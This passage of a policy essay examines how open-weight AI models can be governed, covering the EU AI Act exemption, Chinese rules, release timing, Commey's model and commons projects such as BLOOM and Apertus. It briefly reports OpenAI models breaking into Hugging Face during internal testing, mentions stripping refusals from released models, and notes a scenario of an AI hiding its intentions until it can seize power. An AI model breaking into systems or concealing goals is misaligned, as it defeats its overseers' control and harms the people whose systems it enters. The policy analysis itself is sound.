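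For ordinary products, then, the argument that open release leaves regulators with no one to hold responsible is fairly weak, because most discrimination, bad advice and breaches of privacy come from organisations that regulators can find and penalise. The argument is much stronger when the user intends harm and has taken care to hide.

Lawful deployers pose problems too. The hospital may know very little about how the developer trained the model, so holding the hospital solely responsible could punish the wrong party. If a small software firm modified the model before the hospital received it, the three organisations can blame one another. Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who bears responsibility when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes after its release, and they offer no answer. A legislature could settle much of this by deciding in advance which records each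 party must keep and which failures it must insure against.

Rules for deployers can also depend on features that openness weakens. For example, governments may want AI-generated pictures and text to carry a hidden watermark so that people can recognise them. A hosted service can add the watermark to everything it produces, but someone with the weights can run the model without adding it, and can often remove a watermark that the developer built into the model.

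### The European exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose models but exempts developers of open models from some of these duties. To qualify, a developer must license the model for anyone to use, change and share, and must publish its weights and information about its design and use. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add models trained with less computation on other grounds, such as their capabilities.

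| Duty | Closed model | Open model that qualifies | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
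| Test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

Under the Act, these duties took effect for new models in August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

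The EU's open-source exemption is narrower than its name suggests. The Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences whose restrictions depend on the number of users, which seems to exclude Meta's Llama. The $10 billion clause in the licence for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could well disqualify that model too. That may not matter much, because a model as capable as GLM-5.3 would be a strong candidate for the systemic-risk category, which the exemption doesn't cover.

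The exemption seems sensible for a university group that publishes a small model. The group has no customers to inform and no compliance department, and anybody can test what it has released. The exemption is harder to defend for a commercial developer whose model falls just below the threshold. Such a developer is allowed to omit technical documents that describe how it trained and tested the model, and inspectors can't recover most of that information from the weights. Chae and colleagues' survey of 500 model cards gives little reason to expect developers to volunteer it.

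A larger problem is that some of the duties assume a developer can still control its model. Tse and colleagues note that the EU rules require open developers with systemic-risk models to track serious incidents, but that a developer can't see what people do with downloaded copies. It can look for patterns of abuse on its own hosted service and watch public sites for modified versions, but it would miss anything done in private. The Commission may also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that has published the weights could comply only formally.

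People who modify a model can become its "provider" under the Act and take on duties of their own. Tse and colleagues say this happens when a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines use computing power as a rough test, with a threshold of one third of what the original training required. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who strips out the safeguards and republishes the model would probably stay below the threshold, although few modifications matter more to public safety. This looks like a gap, which regulators could narrow by also counting modifications meant to disable safeguards.

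### An antitrust bargain for open releases

Most of the rules described so far try to limit open release. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Gupta, Fuller and Speer (2026) propose using the law to encourage open release under supervision. Leading American developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate against security threats without risking a lawsuit for collusion. Gupta and colleagues would grant this on the condition that each company using the safe harbour publishes capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations.

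The safe harbour covers cooperation between competitors. Gupta and colleagues do not present it as protecting a developer whose open model helps someone commit a crime, so it does not resolve whether that developer is responsible.

The plan gives regulators a checkpoint before each release and gives companies a reason to keep using it, because they could lose the antitrust protection if they stopped. It might also draw some users away from Chinese models, whose developers American officials can't easily regulate. Gupta and colleagues think businesses choose those models partly because American open releases are occasional and hard to plan around.

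However, a fixed schedule could put pressure on the evaluators to approve a model. If a company must release a model to the public by June and it does badly on tests in May, both the company and its waiting customers will want it to pass. The evaluators would need secure funding and a clear right to say no. The plan also doesn't cover models after their release, and it would not bind Z.ai.

### Open models in a controlled state

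The Chinese government controls online services more tightly than almost any other, yet *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. If open release left governments with nothing to regulate, we might expect China to forbid it.

China regulates AI mostly by controlling services. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer it to the public in mainland China, whether or not the model's weights are public. If a service could influence public opinion, the company behind it must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. A Beijing start-up that builds a chatbot on a free copy of Alibaba's Qwen must follow the same rules as Alibaba, and the authorities can close it down if it doesn't.

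The government can also influence developers before they publish, and some of the effects remain in the released weights. DeepSeek's models censored certain answers even when American testers ran them on their own machines. Foreign users can undo this, though. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

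Chinese policy seems to rely more on advice to address the risks of open weights themselves. Tse and colleagues cite a safety framework in which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users of the risks and specify prohibited uses. This guidance leaves much to the companies, and Z.ai described its two-week delay as its own decision.

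China is a good counterexample to the claim that openness makes control impossible, but other countries would struggle to copy its system and many would not want to. The system depends on licensed internet companies, real-name registration and the power to block foreign websites, including Hugging Face. It has very little independence from the government, which uses it to suppress criticism as well as fraud.

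It also does little for people outside China. Beijing could order Z.ai to delay or cancel a release, but a German hospital attacked with a modified copy of GLM-5.3 would have had to rely on Beijing to use that power before the release, for the benefit of people it doesn't govern.

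## Whether early public access gives institutions more time or less

A government that wants to stop an open-weight model has to act before the weights are released, when it knows least about the harm the model will do. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in 1980. Genus and Stirling quote his summary in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). While a technology is young enough to control, people don't know enough about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, gives the usual reason, which is that a young technology is still changing and its effects become visible only when people deploy it widely and build it into their work.

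Early public access could ease this dilemma by revealing harms while they are small, or worsen it by spreading a technology so quickly that control becomes difficult before anyone has written a rule. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could easily correct, and publishing weights is a poor choice by that standard because nobody can take them back. But he also wanted societies to keep their options open and preferred many small units to dependence on a few large ones, and open weights do better by those standards.

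### Waiting for a small disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues for waiting. He is neutral about open weights and doubts that they will last, but he thinks people who worry about AI should not use their political influence to try to ban them now. He draws on the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid-19 and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models to argue that the public and its leaders resist preparing for a disaster, then react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once the first part of it arrives. He therefore thinks it makes sense to campaign for early action only when waiting for that first "foreshock" would be too late.

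Alexander thinks the response to AI hacking can wait. Criminals with open models may do billions of dollars of damage, but he expects governments to panic and ban the models long before the internet collapses. He thinks the same of bioterrorism, because most bioterrorists are incompetent. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person will kill two. He expects even that to bring a ban. He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI that wants to seize power, since it would hide its intentions until it was confident of winning.

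Alexander himself raises the strongest counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. He replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

A rough calculation with invented inputs shows how much depends on that reply. Suppose there are two serious attempts a year, at random times, and AI takes six months to go from helping attackers modestly to helping them enormously. The chance of no attempt in those six months is e⁻¹, or about 37 percent. If AI doubles the rate of attempts, the chance falls to about 14 percent. Even 14 percent would be a worrying chance of no warning before an attack that could kill thousands.

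Alexander's examples also don't fully support his argument, because they show governments reacting to large disasters and he needs them to react as strongly to something small. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and Covid-19 killed millions. The attacks do show that a shock can produce an institution quickly, because Congress created the Transportation Security Administration about ten weeks later.

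The small Hugging Face break-in drew quick reactions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world might have to pace AI development so that society had time to "harden". Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer called for mandatory rules in his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). In early September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called such incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). All this fits Alexander's theory, but calling for rules is much easier than passing them or paying for an agency to enforce them.

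The warning also did not depend on open weights, since it came from closed models during a company's internal test. Waiting for a first disaster is safer with closed models, because their developers can withdraw them afterwards.

### Bostrom on openness and racing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the opposing argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in 2017, when the leading AI companies still published much of their research. He mainly uses "openness" to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He expected the near-term effects to be mostly good, but worried about the last stage of a race to build AI that equals or surpasses people.

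If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the leader. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs another six months to build and test the means of controlling it. It could pause to do this if it were two years ahead, but with a lead of only a month it would lose its place to a competitor that skipped the work. With more competitors, it is more likely that one will skip it and harder for all of them to agree not to. The same pressure discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable. Bostrom also thought openness might speed up AI progress, leaving less time to improve institutions, but he expected that effect to be modest.

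The argument fits published weights less well than published algorithms. Alexander recalls that he and others objected to OpenAI's early plan to be open because they thought anyone with an advanced model could become a leading developer. Training turned out to need so much computing power that most people who download a model can use it but not build its successor. This is a fair reply, but it will become weaker if models can do more of the research themselves. Companies with some computing power can already build on open models, as Anysphere did with Moonshot's. But a close race doesn't require openness, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete fiercely while keeping the weights of their best models private.

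Bostrom's most useful point for institutions is that openness about capabilities is separate from openness about code. If outsiders know what AI can do and what its developers expect next, society can plan and a government can see when to intervene, even if nobody publishes the code. Publishing the code might make government control harder, because development would spread across more organisations and countries.

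ChatGPT showed millions of people what a language model could do, even though its weights were private. A law requiring developers to report what their unreleased models can do would give officials even earlier notice. But company reports are an imperfect substitute for independent tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek's own figures made its model look about six months more advanced than it was.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

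On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that described much the same problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints it in full. The signatories write that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow everyone down together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

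The statement had 1,224 signatories when Mowshowitz wrote about it and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. The companies have a stake in the matter, since rules that slowed competitors might benefit those in the lead. Still, their staff were saying that no existing institution could deliberately slow the development of even the closed models they were building. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement was too mild and doubted that security measures or oversight would contain an AI that was improving itself.

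Ball, who had called open weights an insurance policy in March, also signed it, by then as an OpenAI employee. He said he did not know whether slowing down would be necessary, but that failing to plan for it would be negligent. These positions are compatible, because someone can want copies of current models that no government can take away and also want a way to slow the training of future models.

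The statement doesn't mention open weights, but a pacing agreement would have to cover the companies that publish them. If the leading companies stopped for six months while Z.ai and Moonshot carried on, much of the lead could disappear. Limits on training would be no harder to apply to those two companies than to closed developers of similar size, because they too hold the only copies of their models before release. Persuading them and the Chinese government to join would be the hard part.

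Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, thinks American open models would help the United States and China agree on limits. If only China published advanced models, an American proposal to limit them could look like an attempt to cripple Chinese industry. If both countries published them, both would give up something similar by accepting limits. Hedlin proposes that Washington commit tens of billions of dollars to paying American developers for open models that meet performance and safety standards. The diplomatic argument is plausible but untested, and the policy could put more capable models into circulation before the two governments had agreed on anything.

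### The adaptation buffer

AI policy researcher Helen Toner assumes that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (spring 2025), she called the time between a capability appearing in the most advanced models and reaching widely available ones the "adaptation buffer". During this period, people can prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments to pay more attention to such preparation, alongside efforts to limit what AI systems can do.

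The buffer is temporary because any fixed capability soon runs on less powerful hardware. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government could track the few clusters able to train the most advanced model. But it would have to watch more and more people to keep a particular skill, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone indefinitely, and it would still fail. Toner would rather use the time to secure critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and plan for recovery after an attack.

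She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a new capability, and she values the fact that open models now arrive months or years after closed ones. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by measuring how much a model helps novices with biology. On this account, the buffer runs from when a capability becomes known to when it becomes widely accessible. A developer that published its test results immediately and its weights a year later would therefore give institutions more time than one that published both together, whether immediately or after a delay.

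For advanced hacking, a buffer of this kind lasted about four months in 2026, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to Z.ai's announcement of the open-weight GLM-5.3. During that time, on 14 July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects software flaws found with AI, checks and ranks them, and passes them to defenders of government systems and critical infrastructure. Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws when it was announced, but *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that the White House gave no figures on how quickly they were being fixed.

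Toner acknowledges that the buffer might be too short. Several threats might arrive at once, critical infrastructure might be too hard to secure in time, or someone might find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also excludes the danger of AI systems seizing power, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### Thirty-four months and four to seven

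Hardly any AI-specific laws have been in place long enough to show how fast legislatures can respond, but the available dates suggest they are slow. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's safety disclosure law, 34 months later, in September 2025. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* uses these dates to argue that legislators are unlikely to produce stricter laws within a year, since a fairly light one took almost three.

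Open models can catch up with closed ones within months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared each open model with closed models that got similar results and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven on longer simulated attacks.

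| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 | 34 months |
| Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | He signs SB 53 | 12 months |
| ChatGPT's launch | Britain founds its AI institute | 12 months |
| A closed model reaches a given level of hacking skill | An open model matches it | 4 to 7 months |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 | The US government orders it to suspend foreign access | 3 days |

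At that pace, open models could catch up with a leading closed model five to eight times in 34 months. A legislature that started work when a closed model first showed a dangerous skill would probably still be debating when a model with the same skill became available for anyone to download.

The comparison has obvious weaknesses. ChatGPT was not a dangerous hacking tool, and drafting of SB 53 did not begin when ChatGPT was released. Counting from the veto of SB 1047 instead gives 12 months, which is still longer than the gap. Britain set up its institute also in 12 months, but the institute had no power to compel companies.

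The size of the gap is also uncertain. AISI gives less weight to the long simulated attacks because it ran fewer of them, and it does not claim that open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Other estimates are similar. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that an AISI official said in June that open models were five to seven months behind. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data suggesting a gap of four to eight months in general ability. But all these figures compare test results, and attackers may take longer to put a new model to use, or never manage it. Low prices could speed them up. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

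The gap also starts again with each new closed model, whereas a legislature has to create a regulator only once. A regulator that already had the power to order tests and delay releases might do both within four months. This is a good reason to create one before the first disaster, although Alexander thinks the public is least willing to pay for it then.

The dates also do not show whether openness slowed legislators down or sped them up. The product that caught their attention was closed, and open and closed models both improved during the debate. The fastest action in the table, the June order on Fable 5, was an emergency measure against a closed model, so closed models can prompt rushed action too.

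### Who gets delayed

Withholding a model gains useful time only if it delays attackers more than defenders. Commey examines this condition mathematically for a finished AI system that can help with both attack and defence. In his model, if the developer keeps the weights private, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute. A state agency might steal the weights, train its own system on the model's answers or use a foreign equivalent. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software has fewer options.

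Each group waits a random time for its substitute, with an average wait of 1/λ years, where λ is the group's rate. Commey's starting rates are 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. His main result is that withholding gives attackers an advantage in access exactly when their rate is higher than the defenders'. Here "advantage" means more time with the capability, with earlier years counting for more.

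The chance that a group still has no substitute for the model after t years is e^(−λt). After one year, that chance is 39 percent for attackers and 50 percent for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, immediate release adds more to the defenders' expected capability at that date, because without it they would be more likely to still lack a substitute.

That does not make release the better policy. A third group, opportunists such as unskilled criminals, can hardly get substitutes, so release gives them almost the full benefit of the model. Another drawback is that nobody can reverse a release. To weigh all the effects together, Commey scores four policies on social welfare, then repeats the comparison with 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

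| Policy | Score with the starting values (higher is better) | Share of the 2,048 combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model on a controlled service | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Give it to selected defenders first, then publish | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Publish the weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Publish the weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the competing effects and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. The controlled service was best in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3 percent with wider ones. It was best in 2.5 percent of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2 percent when misuse was in the highest quarter. Placing a higher value on the ordinary benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition,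 had a similarly large effect in the opposite direction.

The results also depend on several simplifying assumptions. The two groups find substitutes independently, so one leak cannot supply both at once. A substitute is either adequate or useless. Skilled attackers can remove a published model's safeguards, so the safeguards deter only opportunists. The developer keeps any promise it makes about timing.

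The result most relevant to institutions is that a head start for defenders, which resembles Toner's buffer, works only if they put their protections in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Suppose that on average defenders need two years and attackers need three months, and that the developer waits one year before publishing. The defenders then have only an 11 percent chance of finishing in time. Waiting forever would barely improve their chances, because the attackers would usually still find a substitute first.

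Commey's model does not include a regulator or legislature, but the same formula gives a rough estimate of how often one would act before attackers do. If attackers need six months on average to get hold of a model, in line with AISI's gap, and the developer never publishes, a legislature that takes 34 months on average would finish first about 15 percent of the time. An existing agency that could issue and enforce an order in two months would finish first 75 percent of the time. The six-month figure is the weak point, because the gap between release dates is not the time a particular attacker needs to get hold of a model. Commey lists that time among six quantities that nobody has yet measured.

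## Whether openness is enough

An agency that could issue and enforce an order within two months would need a statute, staff, computers and a budget, and publishing a model's weights provides none of these. Many supporters of openness accept this. They hold the "not sufficient" half of the claim that openness is necessary but not sufficient. They think open models can help produce working institutions only if something else is added, and they disagree about what that is.

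### What might be missing

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that open models lack public money and public services. Free software spread because almost anyone with a computer could run it, but a large model costs a lot to run as well as to train. Companies also often withhold the later training and connected tools that turn raw weights into a useful product. The paper compares this to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a private guide to find anything.

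Their remedy is public AI, meaning models, computing and services that public bodies fund and govern for general use. Governments would pay for a model's whole life, including the cost of answering users' questions. People outside the big technology companies could build on competitive models. Bodies that answer to the public, such as national laboratories and universities, would host the models. Private companies would make commitments on openness and safety.

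One objection is that open source will catch up on its own with time. Tan and colleagues reply that well-funded private companies trained all the strongest and most-used open models. In May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, and 29,000 for Ai2's OLMo 2-7B. Another objection is that commercial hosts already offer open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues answer that a host can change its terms and a company like Meta can stop publishing models. This reply is more convincing for future models than for copies people already have.

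*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes open access, where anyone may take from a resource and nobody has to look after it, from a commons, where a defined community makes rules for a resource it shares. Publishing weights creates only open access. Copying a dataset does not use it up, but somebody has to check it, document it, host it and defend its licence, and those people have limited time. A commons needs rules about who does this work and who pays for it.

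A third answer is that the intended users need the means to use what developers publish. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, borrow from system safety, a branch of engineering that explains accidents by how people, machines and organisations interact. They distinguish between what a developer publishes, what people can then do with it, and the effects the developer wanted. In their invented example, an organisation publishes a model of a minority dialect, with its weights, code and training data, so that local schools and civic bodies can adapt it. The speakers may lack the computers to do this, or may not know that "open source" means they are allowed to change the model. Someone else may own the training data and refuse to publish the next version. An office that does adapt the model may later need the developer's help to maintain it. The example is plausible, but Paris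 and Rismani don't test it on a real project, so it can't show how often openness fails in these ways.

James Landay, a director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, thinks "open" is too generous a term for open-weight models. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he calls downloadable weights without training data "open distribution" and says that universities should build fully open models because they can plan beyond a product cycle. Landay works for a university and so has an interest in this proposal, but the Swiss case below gives it some support.

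All these additions would help with capacity, and some would help with knowledge or independence, but none would give anyone legal authority over an AI company. A public body that runs a good AI service is a provider, like a public hospital, which does not inspect private hospitals. Tan and colleagues accept that regulation is essential but think it does little to guarantee access. So a government that did everything they ask would still need to create a regulator.

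### Ostrom's conditions for lasting shared governance

There is a well-developed theory of what makes shared governance of a commons last. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each one gets the full benefit of adding an animal but shares the damage from overgrazing with the others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture without rules. She studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations, and in 1990 she identified eight conditions that long-lasting systems tended to meet. The table applies these conditions to farmers who share a canal and to people who share an AI model.

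| Condition | Farmers sharing a canal | People sharing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which fields may take water | Everyone knows what the project shares and who belongs to it |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Those who take more water do more repairs | Those who use more computing contribute more data, money or work |
| Collective choice | Farmers can help to change the rules | People affected by the rules can help to change them |
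| Monitoring | Guards who answer to the farmers check the gates | Members can check the training data, the model and the use of computing |
| Graduated penalties | A small fine first, a lost turn later | A warning first, loss of access later |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A village meeting | A quick hearing about data or credit |
| Freedom to organise | The state lets farmers run the canal | The law recognises the project's trust, cooperative or foundation |
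| Nested layers | Canal groups belong to a river-wide body | Projects belong to national or international bodies |

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* treats collective choice as the condition that most clearly separates a commons from a company, whose owners set the rules, and from a regulator, which gets its rules from a statute. We can therefore use Ostrom's list to test whether an open project could govern itself, but not whether it would lead to a body that can constrain outsiders.

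Penalties are the hardest condition for an open model to meet. A farmer who breaks the rules can lose a turn at the water, but no one can take the weights back from a user who does the same. Computing power is much more like water, since two people can't use the same chip for different jobs at once and its owner can turn someone away. If Ostrom's theory applies to AI, it probably applies better to shared computers than to published models.

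### BLOOM

BigScience is probably the best-known attempt to build a large language model collectively. The research workshop released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, in 2022. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. The organisers sent 200 to 300 invitations and then let anyone join, which brought in more than 1,000 volunteers from 250 organisations. The volunteers divided into working groups on subjects such as data and modelling. Hugging Face coordinated the project, and the French government subsidised its use of Jean Zay, a public supercomputer.

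BigScience met several of Ostrom's conditions, at least partly. It had a recognisable membership, its working groups formed layers within a larger project, and the French state helped it organise. The volunteers could also monitor much of the work because they were doing it themselves.

The project's collective choice was much weaker. Hugging Face had organised the project, between 12 and 45 of its employees worked on it full-time, and only the company dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. Volunteers could argue for a decision in their working group, but the company's chief scientific officer had the final say.

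There were practical reasons for this. A member of EleutherAI told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience's committees were slow and produced compromises rather than agreement. A training run on a borrowed supercomputer can't be delayed until a thousand people agree. Hugging Face also benefited, because it used lessons from the project in developing its own products.

BLOOM's licence prohibited a list of harmful uses, but BigScience had no graduated penalties for people who broke it. BigScience was also a temporary workshop. Its members took code and skills to companies such as Mistral and Cohere, but its working groups did not become a permanent body. This is fairly good evidence that an open project with many willing volunteers doesn't automatically develop shared control, although the organisers had set out to build a model rather than an institution.

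### Fourteen open projects

To find out how typical such arrangements are, Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. They started from a list of 250 heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face. The list contained no community-driven projects, so they added several they already knew about. One researcher labelled the themes in each transcript and another checked the labels. One of the four researchers works for Hugging Face, which ran one of the projects and coordinated another.

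They found five ways of running a project.

| Who runs it | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM, SCB 10X's Typhoon | The company |
| One research institute | Ai2's OLMo, AI Singapore's SEA-LION, BAAI's Aquila | The institute, though partners and donors have some influence |
| Several institutions | OpenGPT-X | The partners, under a formal agreement |
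| Volunteers with a non-profit sponsor | EleutherAI's Pythia, SpeakLeash's Bielik, Cohere for AI's Aya | Mostly a core team, while volunteers lead some of the work |
| Volunteers with a company sponsor | BigScience's BLOOM | Working groups, but the company has the final say |

OpenGPT-X, a project of ten German organisations, came closest to dividing authority between separate bodies. One partner led the project and each of the others had a defined job, such as evaluating the model. But the partners shared decisions because their grant required a contract, and they might well have done the same for a model they kept private.

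The volunteer projects shared less power than their size suggests. The online community of SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, had about 3,500 members, about 100 of them active, but the founders made the critical decisions about training. EleutherAI let volunteers start and lead projects, but its staff made the decisions about software that thousands of people relied on, after listening to the community.

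Training a model is harder to share than writing software. It requires scarce experts and expensive computers, and the team has to plan most of it in advance. Outsiders can help more easily with data and tests, or by adapting the model after its release, when the main decisions have already been made. Users also tend not to stay with one model. Linåker and colleagues cite research which found that people on Hugging Face gather around a new model and soon move on to a newer one. By contrast, the farmers Ostrom studied had a strong reason to maintain their canal because they could not move to a better one every few months.

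Interviewees said very little about safety or responsible use, which the researchers call striking. This may be partly because the researchers asked about collaboration, motives and coordination. Still, nothing in the interviews suggests that these projects were developing rules to constrain how people use AI.

The study also covered mostly successful, well-known projects, whose developers may have described their own methods too favorably. It did not compare these projects with closed models, whose developers probably share even fewer decisions with outsiders. The study can therefore show that openness often exists without shared control, but not whether openness makes shared control more likely.

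### Open weights without public computing, and the reverse

If open projects lack computing, a government could supply it. Lovén, a computer scientist at the University of Oulu in Finland, warns in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) that this can just replace one gatekeeper with another. When weights are public but computing is private, the owners of the chips decide who can examine a large model. That power passes to whoever runs the public computing body if it owns the chips but the models are closed. Lovén adds that providing only public weights or only public computing can be worse than providing neither, because companies and officials adapt to the one that exists and exploit the absence of the other.

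Suppose a country of ten million people has €300 million to make its hospitals, schools and regulators less dependent on foreign AI companies. It spends nothing on computers, tells public offices to use open-weight models, and trains their staff. Its health inspectorate then wants to test the model that a large hospital uses to decide which patients to see first. The inspectorate can download the same model in an afternoon, but it has to rent chips to run it, so a cloud company can still raise its prices or cut off the inspectorate's access. That company may also supply the hospital, which would give it some interest in the result.

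Suppose instead that the country builds a computing centre and pays a company to run a closed model there. The inspectorate no longer has to rent chips. But the supplier's contract determines whether inspectors can look inside the model, and a committee at the centre determines how much time they get. If the health minister appoints the committee, inspectors whose findings could embarrass the minister may wait a long time for access.

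Combining open models with public computing solves only part of the problem. Suppose a public computing centre can provide 20 million hours of chip time a year and applicants ask for 60 million. The committee has to refuse two thirds of the time requested, however open the models are. Lovén recognises that public computing moves the gatekeeping to whoever designs the allocation rules. He thinks some arrangements can work, including a computing cooperative that must provide open-weight models and a network of shared computing centres under open-weight licences. The licences, contracts and allocation rules need to tie open models and public computing together, so that nobody can keep one and drop the other.

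In the imagined country, a law might require open weights for every model at the centre, reserve 5 percent of the centre's computing for regulators, and let applicants appeal the committee's refusals. That would partly meet Ostrom's conditions on boundaries and disputes. But the inspectorate's protection would come from the law, and openness would be one of the law's requirements.

Lovén is least convincing when he suggests that a partial programme may be worse than nothing. His short opinion piece leaves formal testing of this claim to future research. With open weights but no public computing, the inspectorate can still choose between several cloud companies and run smaller models on its own machines. With neither, it would have to ask the developer for permission. The inspectorate seems better off with half of the programme, provided the government does not treat that half as a reason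 to stop.

### Apertus

Switzerland has tried something close to the full programme with Apertus, a family of fully open models from two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The latest version comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team uses only openly available training data and publishes a charter of the principles it wants the models to follow.

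According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the launch of Alps, a public supercomputer with 11,000 advanced chips, triggered Switzerland's decision to build a national model. Switzerland therefore had a public computing centre, two strong universities and a way to fund them before it had an open model. On this evidence, the institutions produced the openness, the reverse of what optimists predict.

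Public bodies pay for most of it. CSCS provides the computing, and in *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, the ETH Board announced 20 million Swiss francs for the wider Swiss AI Initiative for 2025 to 2028. Companies and donors also contribute, and the telecoms company Swisscom is a strategic partner. Xu and colleagues say the project behind version 1.5 had an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip). At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would be worth $18 million, so the free computing probably matters about as much as the cash.

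The universities and the computing centre also make the decisions. Three academics lead Apertus, and one of them, Martin Jaggi, sits on the steering committee of the wider initiative, according to Swisscom (2025). Outsiders have a limited role. A month before the release, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tested the models and found problems that the team had missed. The team also gave outside safety evaluators copies of the models with their refusals removed. But the chapter on governance by Xu and colleagues does not describe any vote for users, or any outside body that can block a release. Anyone who disagrees with a principle in the charter can retrain the model, as Xu and colleagues point out, but this gives them no say in the original.

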